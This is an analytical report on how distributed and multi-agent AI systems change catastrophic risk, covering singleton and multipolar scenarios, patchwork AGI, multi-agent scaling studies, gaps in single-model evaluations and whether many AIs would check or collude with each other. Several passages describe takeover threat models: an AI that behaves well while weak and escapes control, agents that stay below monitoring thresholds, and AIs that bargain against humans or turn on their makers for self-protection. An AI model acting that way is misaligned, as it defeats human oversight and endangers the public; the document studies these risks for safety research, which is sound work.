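# How Distributed AI Systems Change Catastrophic Risk and Strategic Stability

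## What a distributed AI system is, and which assumptions it tests

A distributed AI system is one whose abilities, goals, hardware or ownership are spread over many parts, so that no single part is "the AI". One example is ten thousand copies of a model that a company runs on a single problem. Another is a collection of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision) that belong to many strangers and pass messages and work to one another over the internet. These two systems don't have much in common except that both have many parts, and an argument about risk that holds for one may well fail for the other.

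Most scenarios of AI catastrophe start from a simpler system, a classical agent, which is a decision-maker with a clear boundary, one location, one lasting set of goals and one history. A human fits this description well, and a stock market hardly fits it. A corporation fits it loosely, because its offices are scattered and its managers may disagree about its purpose.

### One system that takes over

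In rough outline, the best-known scenario begins when a laboratory builds an AI that is good at AI research, and the AI uses that skill to improve its own design. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and the AI soon becomes a superintelligence, far better than people at nearly every mental task. Its goals differ from those of its makers. It behaves well while it is weak, escapes the laboratory's control once it is strong enough, and uses its technological lead to take power from everyone else.

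This story ends with a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

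Each feature of the classical agent matters to how we think about AI risk and control. An AI can escape only if there is a boundary for it to cross, and people can pull the plug only if it runs in a particular place. Alignment, the effort to give an AI goals that its makers would endorse, depends on those goals staying the same. Judging the AI by its record requires it to have one continuous history.

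The picture of a single AI shapes research as well as stories. According to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), developers compete to build the single most capable model, and benchmarks (standardised tests, including one that covers 57 subjects) score one model at a time. Forecasters ask when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, will arrive. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that safety methods also focus on single models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and training shifts that model towards the answers they prefer. Neither paper gives a count of threat models, and both argue for an alternative, so their claim that most work assumes a single AI is the judgement of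 interested parties. It is still believable, because the methods they name do treat models one at a time.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. Bostrom also wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". A democratic world republic would count, and so would a population of independent agents who had all come to accept the same basic values. A fully distributed system could therefore still be a singleton, which is a problem for the view that having many agents is enough to ensure safety.

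Catastrophe also doesn't require a singleton. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a lower threshold called a major strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that moved too early might fail to take over and still kill hundreds of millions of people. It might not even seek world domination. In a world with several powerful AIs, one might turn on its makers just to gain room to act, or to protect itself from stronger AIs. So a multipolar world can make total domination less likely and still leave many paths to catastrophe.

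### Four things that can be spread out

The first thing a developer can distribute is hardware. Training a large model takes many chips working together, but they can be in different buildings. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centres. This is multi-site training, in which one developer, or a few, train a single model across several sites. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute hardware over the internet, so the machines differ in ownership as well as location.

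A trained model is a set of files, so a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Each running copy, or instance, has its own conversation or task. One company can therefore control a very large number of AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down and had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 of the company's agents worked on it for 88 hours.

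Agents can also multiply without a person starting each one. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe an agent that handles a hard task by starting copies of itself, giving each a piece and merging the results. Any copy that gets stuck can do the same. The number of agents then rises and falls with the difficulty of the work, so a count may be out of date within minutes.

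Abilities are spread out when different agents have different skills. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a request for a financial report. The request goes to an orchestrator, which is a program or model that splits a task among other agents and combines their results. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a third runs code on the figures to look for trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. In the extreme case, a network of agents has general ability even though no single agent in it does. Tomašev and colleagues call this patchwork AGI.

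People have ordinary reasons to build such teams, even if they aren't planning for patchwork AGI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, points out that specialists can work in parallel, that a single agent is a single point of failure, and that some agents can test the others' output for weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Cost is another reason. Tomašev and colleagues note that a top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use a cheaper one that is good enough.

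Finally, ownership can be spread among people who have never met. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building multi-purpose agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook is a social network where AI agents interact. Evans and colleagues treat both as early glimpses of a world where billions of human and artificial minds interact. People control the agents on their own computers, and no central organization has authority over all the agents.

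These four vary independently. One company can run thousands of copies of a model in a single building. A single model can be trained across several sites. A thousand owners can each run the same freely downloadable model, which makes ownership about as scattered as possible even though abilities hardly differ between machines. One firm can also keep a team of different specialist AIs in-house.

An argument about distributed AI may depend on how widely a system is spread across hardware and owners, or on how varied its parts are. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the deepest scientific breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents, and they rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). Hong and Page showed that, on sufficiently hard problems, a group of problem-solvers with varied methods can be expected to beat a group of the best individual experts, because the varied group's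 members get stuck in different places and one can continue where another stalls. This result requires variety, and ten thousand copies of one model would all bring much the same methods. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that present multi-agent systems are less diverse than the groups they have in mind. For risk, whether anyone can stop a system depends mostly on its hardware and owners, while whether its parts will all make the same mistake depends heavily on how many of them are copies.

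### Where the idea came from

The debate over one AI or many predates the systems it now concerns. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single project could pull ahead of the whole world, a leap they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of his position. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours instead of years or decades. "Local" is the more important term for distributed AI because it concerns whether the gains would stay within one project.

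Yudkowsky reasoned from evolution. Natural selection produced cats and brains, and people produced science, but cats did not redesign natural selection and science did not redesign the brain. An AI able to rewrite its own design would change the intelligence that does the redesigning. He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), the distance grows exponentially.

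Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computer tools to build better computer tools, a kind of self-improvement loop. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed, having displaced very little. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually build up across a big community of makers and users. He also listed conditions that decide how far a winner gets ahead. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on suppliers all hold the leader back. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They disagreed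 about how strong that loop would be compared with the leaks.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also discussed a distributed version of the leap, in which many AIs trade knowledge and skills and improve together as an economy. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because two AIs with different designs would store what they had learned, such as what an apple is, in forms the other could not read. Each would find it easier to learn everything from scratch. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then settle on standards, and that groups who share standards tend to outcompete those who work alone.

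Events have at least partly supported Hanson on this point. Today's agents read and write ordinary language, and Tomašev and colleagues describe standard protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, for finding and combining skills across agents. But the agents exchange messages and finished work. The learning is stored in each model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the companies with the strongest models keep those private. It seems quite possible that abilities will be pooled across a wide network while a few projects keep the means of making better models.

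One short exchange in the debate anticipated current arguments about states. Yudkowsky allowed that the leap might take two years. Hanson replied that the rest of the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model of AI without a single agent, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He argued that AI will gradually automate human tasks, and therefore AI research, which consists of such tasks. This doesn't require an agent that improves itself, because the improvement happens across a whole system of tools and development work, much as it does in other industries. General ability comes from a growing range of services, including the service of developing new ones.

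Drexler's favourite example of a service was translation. A translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history and psychology, but optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on turning one text into another. He expected people to want agents that plan and act in the world as well, but he doubted that an agent free to rewrite itself without limit would offer anything that a set of services could not. He thought services still carried risks, since they could empower bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services needed further study.

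A year later, in *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a third possibility, in which many generally intelligent AIs work together roughly as people do. He reasoned that even if a developer trained only one AGI, there would be strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. He compared this collective with Drexler's services and with a single AGI built from modules.

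| | Modules of one AGI | Services (CAIS) | Collective of AGIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All together, on one objective | On different tasks | Member by member, with cooperation where it suits the members |
| Likeness of the parts | Different | Different | Fairly alike, perhaps identical at first |
| Ability of each part | Limited to its role | Limited to its service | General |
| Goals of each part | Limited to its role | Limited to its service | Possibly very large in scale |

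Ngo reached no firm conclusion about safety. Members of a collective have to communicate, and people might be able to read their messages, especially if the channel has low bandwidth. Retraining a collective could be harder than retraining one AGI, because it is hard to tell which members deserve credit or blame for a joint result. Members with different goals might work against each other, making the collective less single-minded. Alternatively, competition among members might push the collective towards dangerous behaviour, just as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

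A reader's comment under *AGIs as collectives* suggested that the line between one AI and several may not be sharp, a difficulty that has grown since. Two instances can be identical bit for bit, share a model but not a memory, or share only a training method. As a test, the comment proposed cutting every cable between two groups of computers and seeing whether both still pursue goals. By that test, thousands of copies of one model would count as thousands of agents, but Jan Kulveit has compared such copies to Pando, a forest of aspen trunks growing from a single root.

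More recent writers have gone further than Ngo. Evans and colleagues call the idea of a single vast mind "almost certainly wrong", partly because reasoning models produce something like a debate between several points of view when they work through hard problems. That finding shows that argument helps reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about who will hold power, since all the points of view come from one model under one owner. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, are more cautious. They measure superintelligence against large organisations of people rather than one clever person, and suggest that progress may be better pictured as a series of transformative changes than as a single step.

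### Seven assumptions

Governments also have reason to care whether AI comes as one system or many because it could affect strategic stability, a condition in which no rival gains by striking first or by racing to build up. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. A country whose missiles would survive a surprise attack has little need to fire first, and its enemy has little to gain from launching such an attack. A decisive strategic advantage would upset this stability. If the first project to reach superintelligence wins everything, its rivals have reason to race, and those who fall behind have reason to attack the leader before it finishes.

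Distribution could weaken or strengthen the incentive to race. If many owners have comparable abilities, none can expect to win outright, so they have less to gain from racing. But scattered hardware may prevent rivals from seeing how far a project has progressed, or from attacking it if they are afraid, and that uncertainty can be a reason to race.

Seven assumptions common in AI strategy depend on knowing where one AI ends and the next begins, or where to find it:

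1. Capability is visible in single models, so that testing each model before release reveals what AI can do.
2. Many AIs check each other, because an AI that goes wrong will meet resistance from the rest.
3. Catastrophe needs an agent that intends it, and safety therefore means finding or preventing that agent.
4. Failures stay local, and an error in one system does its damage there.
5. Attacks can be traced to somebody, who can then expect punishment.
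6. Development can be seen and the system stopped, since advanced AI needs large data centres and a data centre has a power supply.
7. Sabotage can deter: states can hold one another back by threatening to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

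## How groups of agents gain abilities that tests of single models miss

AI developers usually look for dangerous abilities in one model at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the usual practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain, followed by an analysis of the results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such tests examine what a model can accomplish itself or enable somebody else to accomplish. Developers can use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often assume that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't do harm with it, and that evaluators will notice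 weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the full version arrives.

Even if both premises are true of a model, they can be false of a group of agents that runs on it. Agents with different skills may together do a job that none can do alone. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and can then reasonably expect to get a result that the model produces only once in ten thousand tries.

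### From specialised agents to general ability

The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues starts from the premise that AI skills are uneven. The same model may answer a doctoral-level question and then get an easy one wrong. Scaffolding, the program around a model that supplies its tools and sets the order of its steps, adds to this unevenness. Scaffolding built for one field tends to help in that field and may hurt in others, so even agents that share a model end up with different specialities.

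Shared protocols then let an agent that lacks a skill find another that has it and pass the task along. An orchestrator may route the tasks, or the agents may buy skills from each other in a market or ask each other directly. The group can now do whatever any member can do, as well as jobs that need several skills in turn. Each new specialist shortens the list of tasks the group can't handle. If nothing that people routinely do remains on that list, the group has become a patchwork AGI.

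This resembles Drexler's services model, but Tomašev and colleagues draw a different lesson for safety. A company that builds a modular AGI on purpose can test it and add safeguards along the way. But a patchwork might form because thousands of businesses each connected a few agents for their own reasons, and then nobody could test the whole system before it was running.

How quickly this could happen depends on the cost of connecting agents. While that cost is high, the network stays sparse. Tomašev and colleagues point to electricity and information technology, where early spending on reorganisation lowered measured productivity before the large gains came. If common standards push the cost of connection close to zero, the network could grow denser faster than people build safety measures for it. A group of agents could also hire humans for physical jobs or narrow expertise. Tomašev and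 colleagues would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

There may be no clear moment when a network of agents becomes generally capable, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signs to watch for. The most direct is that the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. Messages between agents might reveal a stable, heavily connected subgroup, which could be turning into what they call an "intelligence core". A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group was also gathering resources and coordinating more tightly.

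These signs would be hard to read in practice. Agents appear, vanish, copy themselves and act through sub-agents, so even telling them apart takes work. Capable agents might also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want some of the measures to be hidden and to change over time. I think a bigger difficulty is that someone needs access to the agents' messages.

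Tomašev and colleagues imagine supervised markets in which overseers can watch the agents trade. On the open internet, nobody can watch them this way because each owner sees only a small part of the traffic.

The hypothesis also allows for a sudden jump in ability. If the necessary skills already exist across a network but the software assigns work poorly, a new orchestrator that splits tasks and picks tools better could suddenly make the whole network more capable, without any change to the models. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a mathematical model of agent populations. In that model, an operator can tip the group into a coordinated state by improving only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of the channel, and tests of individual agents will not detect the change. Some populations in the model never reach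 that state, however strong the orchestration, so a better orchestrator can't always make up for weak agents.

There is some experimental support for this. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes teams of small specialised agents, directed by one orchestrator, that consistently beat much larger single models on tasks with heavy tool use, even when the larger models also had the tools. The orchestrator's capacity affected the results more than the other agents' capacity did. This shows that a group can outperform a stronger individual, but it falls far short of showing general ability. Tomašev and colleagues support the idea of a patchwork AGI with economic reasoning and examples, but nobody has yet demonstrated one.

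### Many attempts and long chains

Using many copies of a single model can also raise the chance of solving a problem. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a reliable checker recognises a correct solution. Each attempt has a 0.98 chance of failing, so the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.98^200, or a little under 2%. The group therefore has about a 98% chance of solving the problem.

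Suppose that a job has 50 steps, each 98% reliable, and that one failed step ruins the result. The job succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. Adding agents doesn't help if each just takes over one of the steps, and it may lower the chance of success if they misunderstand each other at the handovers.

A checker can also make the chain more reliable. If it catches every failed step and allows one retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chain of 50 steps then succeeds about 98% of the time. Groups should therefore gain most on parallel work with checkable answers, and long sequential jobs become feasible to the extent that agents can check them along the way.

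The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. A model that solves 2% of test problems might have a 2% chance on every problem, or it might always solve the same 2 problems in 100 and never the others. In the second case, 200 attempts do no better than one. Real models fall somewhere in between, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows for 13 fairly small, freely downloadable models and teams of up to 30 agents. On school mathematics problems, one agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right 54.4% of the time. If each agent had had an independent 34.3% chance on every problem, at least one would almost always have been right.

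Even that gain depends on knowing which answer to keep. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let the agents vote, the team gained almost nothing, because a larger vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Averaging rough numerical estimates reduced the error by only about 6%, because about 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model's samples shared on a given question.

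### What experiments with teams have found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison, had mixed results. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. It held the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the members debated with each other. A hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion among members.

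| Type of work | One agent's success rate | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Overall, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but this average hides nearly all of the variation.

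The records of the agents' work suggest that the extremes arose partly because the finance work divided naturally among agents and the Minecraft tasks did not. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined what they found. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a job that only one agent needed to do.

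Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks were a partial exception, since decentralised teams improved slightly on them even though a single agent already did well. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the validation cases, all of which involved software or command-line work.

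In this study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures created in the agents' records. Teams failed whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Checking did reduce omissions, as centralised teams left out a fact they needed at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

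A new orchestrator may not always produce a jump in ability. Kim and colleagues found that on web search, strong agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak agents under a strong one, which is the opposite of what the experiment with small agents suggests. Whether the orchestrator or the agents matter more probably depends on whether it is harder to divide up the task or to do the pieces.

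Some of the advantage that people attribute to teamwork comes from extra computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested single agents and teams on questions that required connecting several facts. They gave both the same number of reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces as it works through a problem. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best type of team 38.0%. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message between agents can't contain more about the correct answer than the information its sender used to write it. An agent that sees all the information and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that reads another agent's summary.

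Real models don't use all the information in their input perfectly, especially when the input is long or noisy. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that structured teams overtook the single agent in the same study when the researchers badly corrupted the text, because dividing the work helped the teams pick out what was relevant.

Testing single agents and teams on equal budgets helps an engineer decide how best to spend a given amount. For safety, it can mislead, because a company, government or criminal group with more money can run a team that uses far more computation than the single agent in the test. The best commercial models still gain from working in such teams. According to R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team on BrowseComp, a test of finding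 obscure information online. Using a team therefore cut its failures by nearly half, even though the single agent already scored far above the 45% threshold.

Teams of agents are also useful for work without a single right answer. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problem-solving tasks. The AI teams surpassed single agents and beat the human teams by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large difference. Generating ideas suits a group because one member's poor suggestion doesn't spoil another's good one.

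Adding agents to a team soon makes it less efficient or less accurate, at least in small experiments. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns of reasoning where one agent needs about 7. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as agents are added, and that one model's accuracy on logical reasoning dropped by 27.45% between one agent and eight. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

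Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, offer a way to measure how much a large team adds. If N agents give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Thirty agents count as thirty if their answers are uncorrelated, but as about 1.2 if the correlation is 0.85, which is roughly what Bertalanič and Fortuna found for copies of one model debating hard multiple-choice questions. On difficult arithmetic problems, debating copies levelled off at about 1.8 because debate made them agree and so removed much of the variety in their answers. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's reached about 6.

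### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes proof, which 10,000 agents found in 88 hours, is rather surprising. The agents all ran on one internal model, and the evidence from small teams suggests that so many copies would repeat one another's mistakes or receive more messages than they could handle.

OpenAI's account suggests how the company avoided that. It divided the agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others looked for a counterexample. Staff encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and only later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. This gave the groups time to find different things before they built on each other's findings.

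Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result as a starting point. By the end, the Navier–Stokes effort had used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars.

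The case fits the arithmetic quite well, because agents could try many approaches in parallel and mathematics is unusually easy to check. But we can't tell from it how much of the success came from using many agents. The model was much stronger than any OpenAI had released, the company installed an improved version partway through, and its account includes no comparison with a single agent given the same 130 billion tokens. People also chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when to share results.

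The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities (points where the speed of the fluid becomes infinite) by combining endless layers of well-behaved solutions. They had not found a way to do this while keeping the outside force on the fluid smooth. The agents closed this last gap in a promising line of research, which the people who knew the method best had not been able to close. OpenAI denies having seen related work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but whether it benefited from that work is disputed.

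### What tests of single models leave out

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary test might miss what a large group can do. An evaluator who gives a model ten attempts at a task with a 2% success rate will see ten failures about 82% of the time. The evaluator would need around 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the success rate is one in 10,000, that number rises to about 30,000, while a group that makes 10,000 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

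A large fleet of agents should widen the gap between test results and real ability more in hacking than in biology, because hacking attempts are easier to check. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so a group of agents can try thousands of approaches and keep whichever succeeds. With a biological weapon, somebody has to make and test each design in a laboratory, which slows every attempt. Good simulations could narrow this difference between the two fields.

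Few published evaluations look for such effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found only two exceptions in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. One was a set of basic multi-agent tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic also lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities it tested for Opus 5, but a good score for managing other agents doesn't show what a fleet of 10,000 could accomplish, and it provides little information about a network whose agents come from several companies.

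The law has a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats the computing power used to train a model as a sign that it may pose serious risks. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced add nothing to that total, because the computation took place while the model was running, not being trained. A network of small specialized models could also stay outside the rules if the training compute for each one fell below the threshold.

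When the agents are copies of one model, the developer has the model and chips needed to test groups as well as single agents, and can report how performance changes with the number of attempts and the money spent. Full-scale tests would be expensive, but smaller trials might be informative. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured teams of up to five agents and predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of no more than 12%. Nobody knows whether such a forecast would hold for thousands of agents, especially if they divide up the work rather than all answer the same question. Developers would also need to repeat the tests when they introduce a new orchestrator, since the old results might no longer apply.

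A patchwork of agents with many owners is much harder to test because it has no release date and its membership changes while people use it. Testing every agent before it joins would still be worthwhile, but only observing the running network could show what the agents do together.

### Copies or a patchwork

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general models, and the most impressive large team consisted of copies of one of them. This is a serious problem for the patchwork hypothesis, because there is less reason to assemble specialists if one model can do nearly everything. Tomašev and colleagues started from the observation that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. General models have since improved a great deal. According to R&D World, Claude Mythos 5, which searched the web so well,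 also scored 85.0% on operating a computer and 88.0% on command-line work.

The evidence conflicts on whether mixing different models improves a team. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on questions with a definite answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest one. When Kim and colleagues mixed models under an orchestrator, the teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of the strong model alone. But NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that teams of eight agents did best when they combined GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that mixing different models was the only change they tried that let a team exceed the ceiling on its effective size. Mixing seems to help when the models are close in ability and make different mistakes, and to hurt when a weak agent replaces a strong one.

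For the next few years, copying looks like the more immediate way for groups of agents to gain abilities that tests miss. It is also the easier of the two to govern, because a fleet of 10,000 copies of a leading model has an owner, costs a lot to run and uses a known model.

The patchwork could still matter when someone without access to a leading model combines weaker ones, as the experiments with small agents suggest. It could also matter when agents are allowed to do different things, even if they all run on the same model. One may have access to a company's private records, another to a bank account and a third to laboratory equipment. Making the models more general doesn't remove those differences, and testing the model alone can't show what the agents could do by pooling their access.

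## Whether many AI systems check each other or act as one

Many people hope that having many advanced AI systems will be safer than having one, because if one tries to seize power, others will be able to stop it. Companies rely on the same idea on a smaller scale when they use one AI to check another's work. Both approaches depend on the AIs not all failing in the same way and not joining forces against the people they are supposed to serve.

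### The case for many AIs

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this hope in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if a large number survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. They think people could then keep some influence, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

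*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay inviting proposals for projects the Foresight Institute could fund, adds some reasons to distrust a single AI project. One organisation would be a single point of failure, and it would probably search its AI for weaknesses less thoroughly than many rivals would. Other countries might also attack it if they thought it was about to take over. The essay concedes that a world of many AIs would also be dangerous, because it would give many people access to powerful biotechnology and hacking tools.

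Drexler, who proposed the services model of AI, thought people could use even very capable AIs to check each other. To deceive people together, several systems would have to support the same false story. People can make that harder by choosing systems with different knowledge and tasks, and by limiting what they remember and what they tell each other.

None of this helps if the first powerful AI eliminates the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model that danger by comparing three lengths of time. The leading AGI needs time A to prepare an attack. A second AGI lags behind by time L and needs time D to prepare its defence. The leader wins if A < L + D. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3. The defence is ready on day 18, and both AGIs survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the leader wins long before its rival can respond.

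Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that the lag and the defence are each likely to take longer than the attack. They prefer a world of many AGIs, but their model suggests that we should expect only one unless people act to change the odds.

### Bargains, wars and copies

In that model, the second AGI defends itself, but it could instead make a deal with the first. AIs that can seriously damage each other have good reason to bargain, and they could divide up resources and settle disputes without giving people anything. The comparison with small states is not very reassuring, because a small state can offer its partners votes, territory or trade, whereas people might have little to offer AIs that already do most of the work.

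If the AIs fail to reach a deal, the fighting could harm people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity may end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. Their preference for many AGIs depends on the assumption that such wars are rare. Ordinary competition among AIs could also harm people, even without war or collusion.

Another weakness of the 10% argument is that it treats each AGI's values as independent. If 100 AGIs did get their values independently, the chance that none of them shares humanity's values would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if all 100 are copies of one model, they will probably have much the same values, and the chance that none shares humanity's is close to the 90% chance with a single AGI.

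### Pando

To count AIs, we need to know where one ends and the next begins. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that our instincts about this come from people and fit AI badly. When a person climbs Everest, their body, mind and motivation all reach the top together, so nobody asks which of them got there.

In plants, different ways of identifying an individual can give different answers. Pando, in Utah, looks like a forest of around 47,000 aspens, but the trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so a logger treats each trunk as an individual, while a geneticist treats the whole forest as one. If a gardener plants a cutting from Pando a hundred miles away, it isn't obvious whether the cutting is still part of Pando.

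The same difficulty arises with AI, because "the AI" could mean one conversation, the weights behind all the conversations, the character a model usually plays, or a family of models with similar training. Like Pando's trunks, instances share an origin, but any one of them can stop while the others continue.

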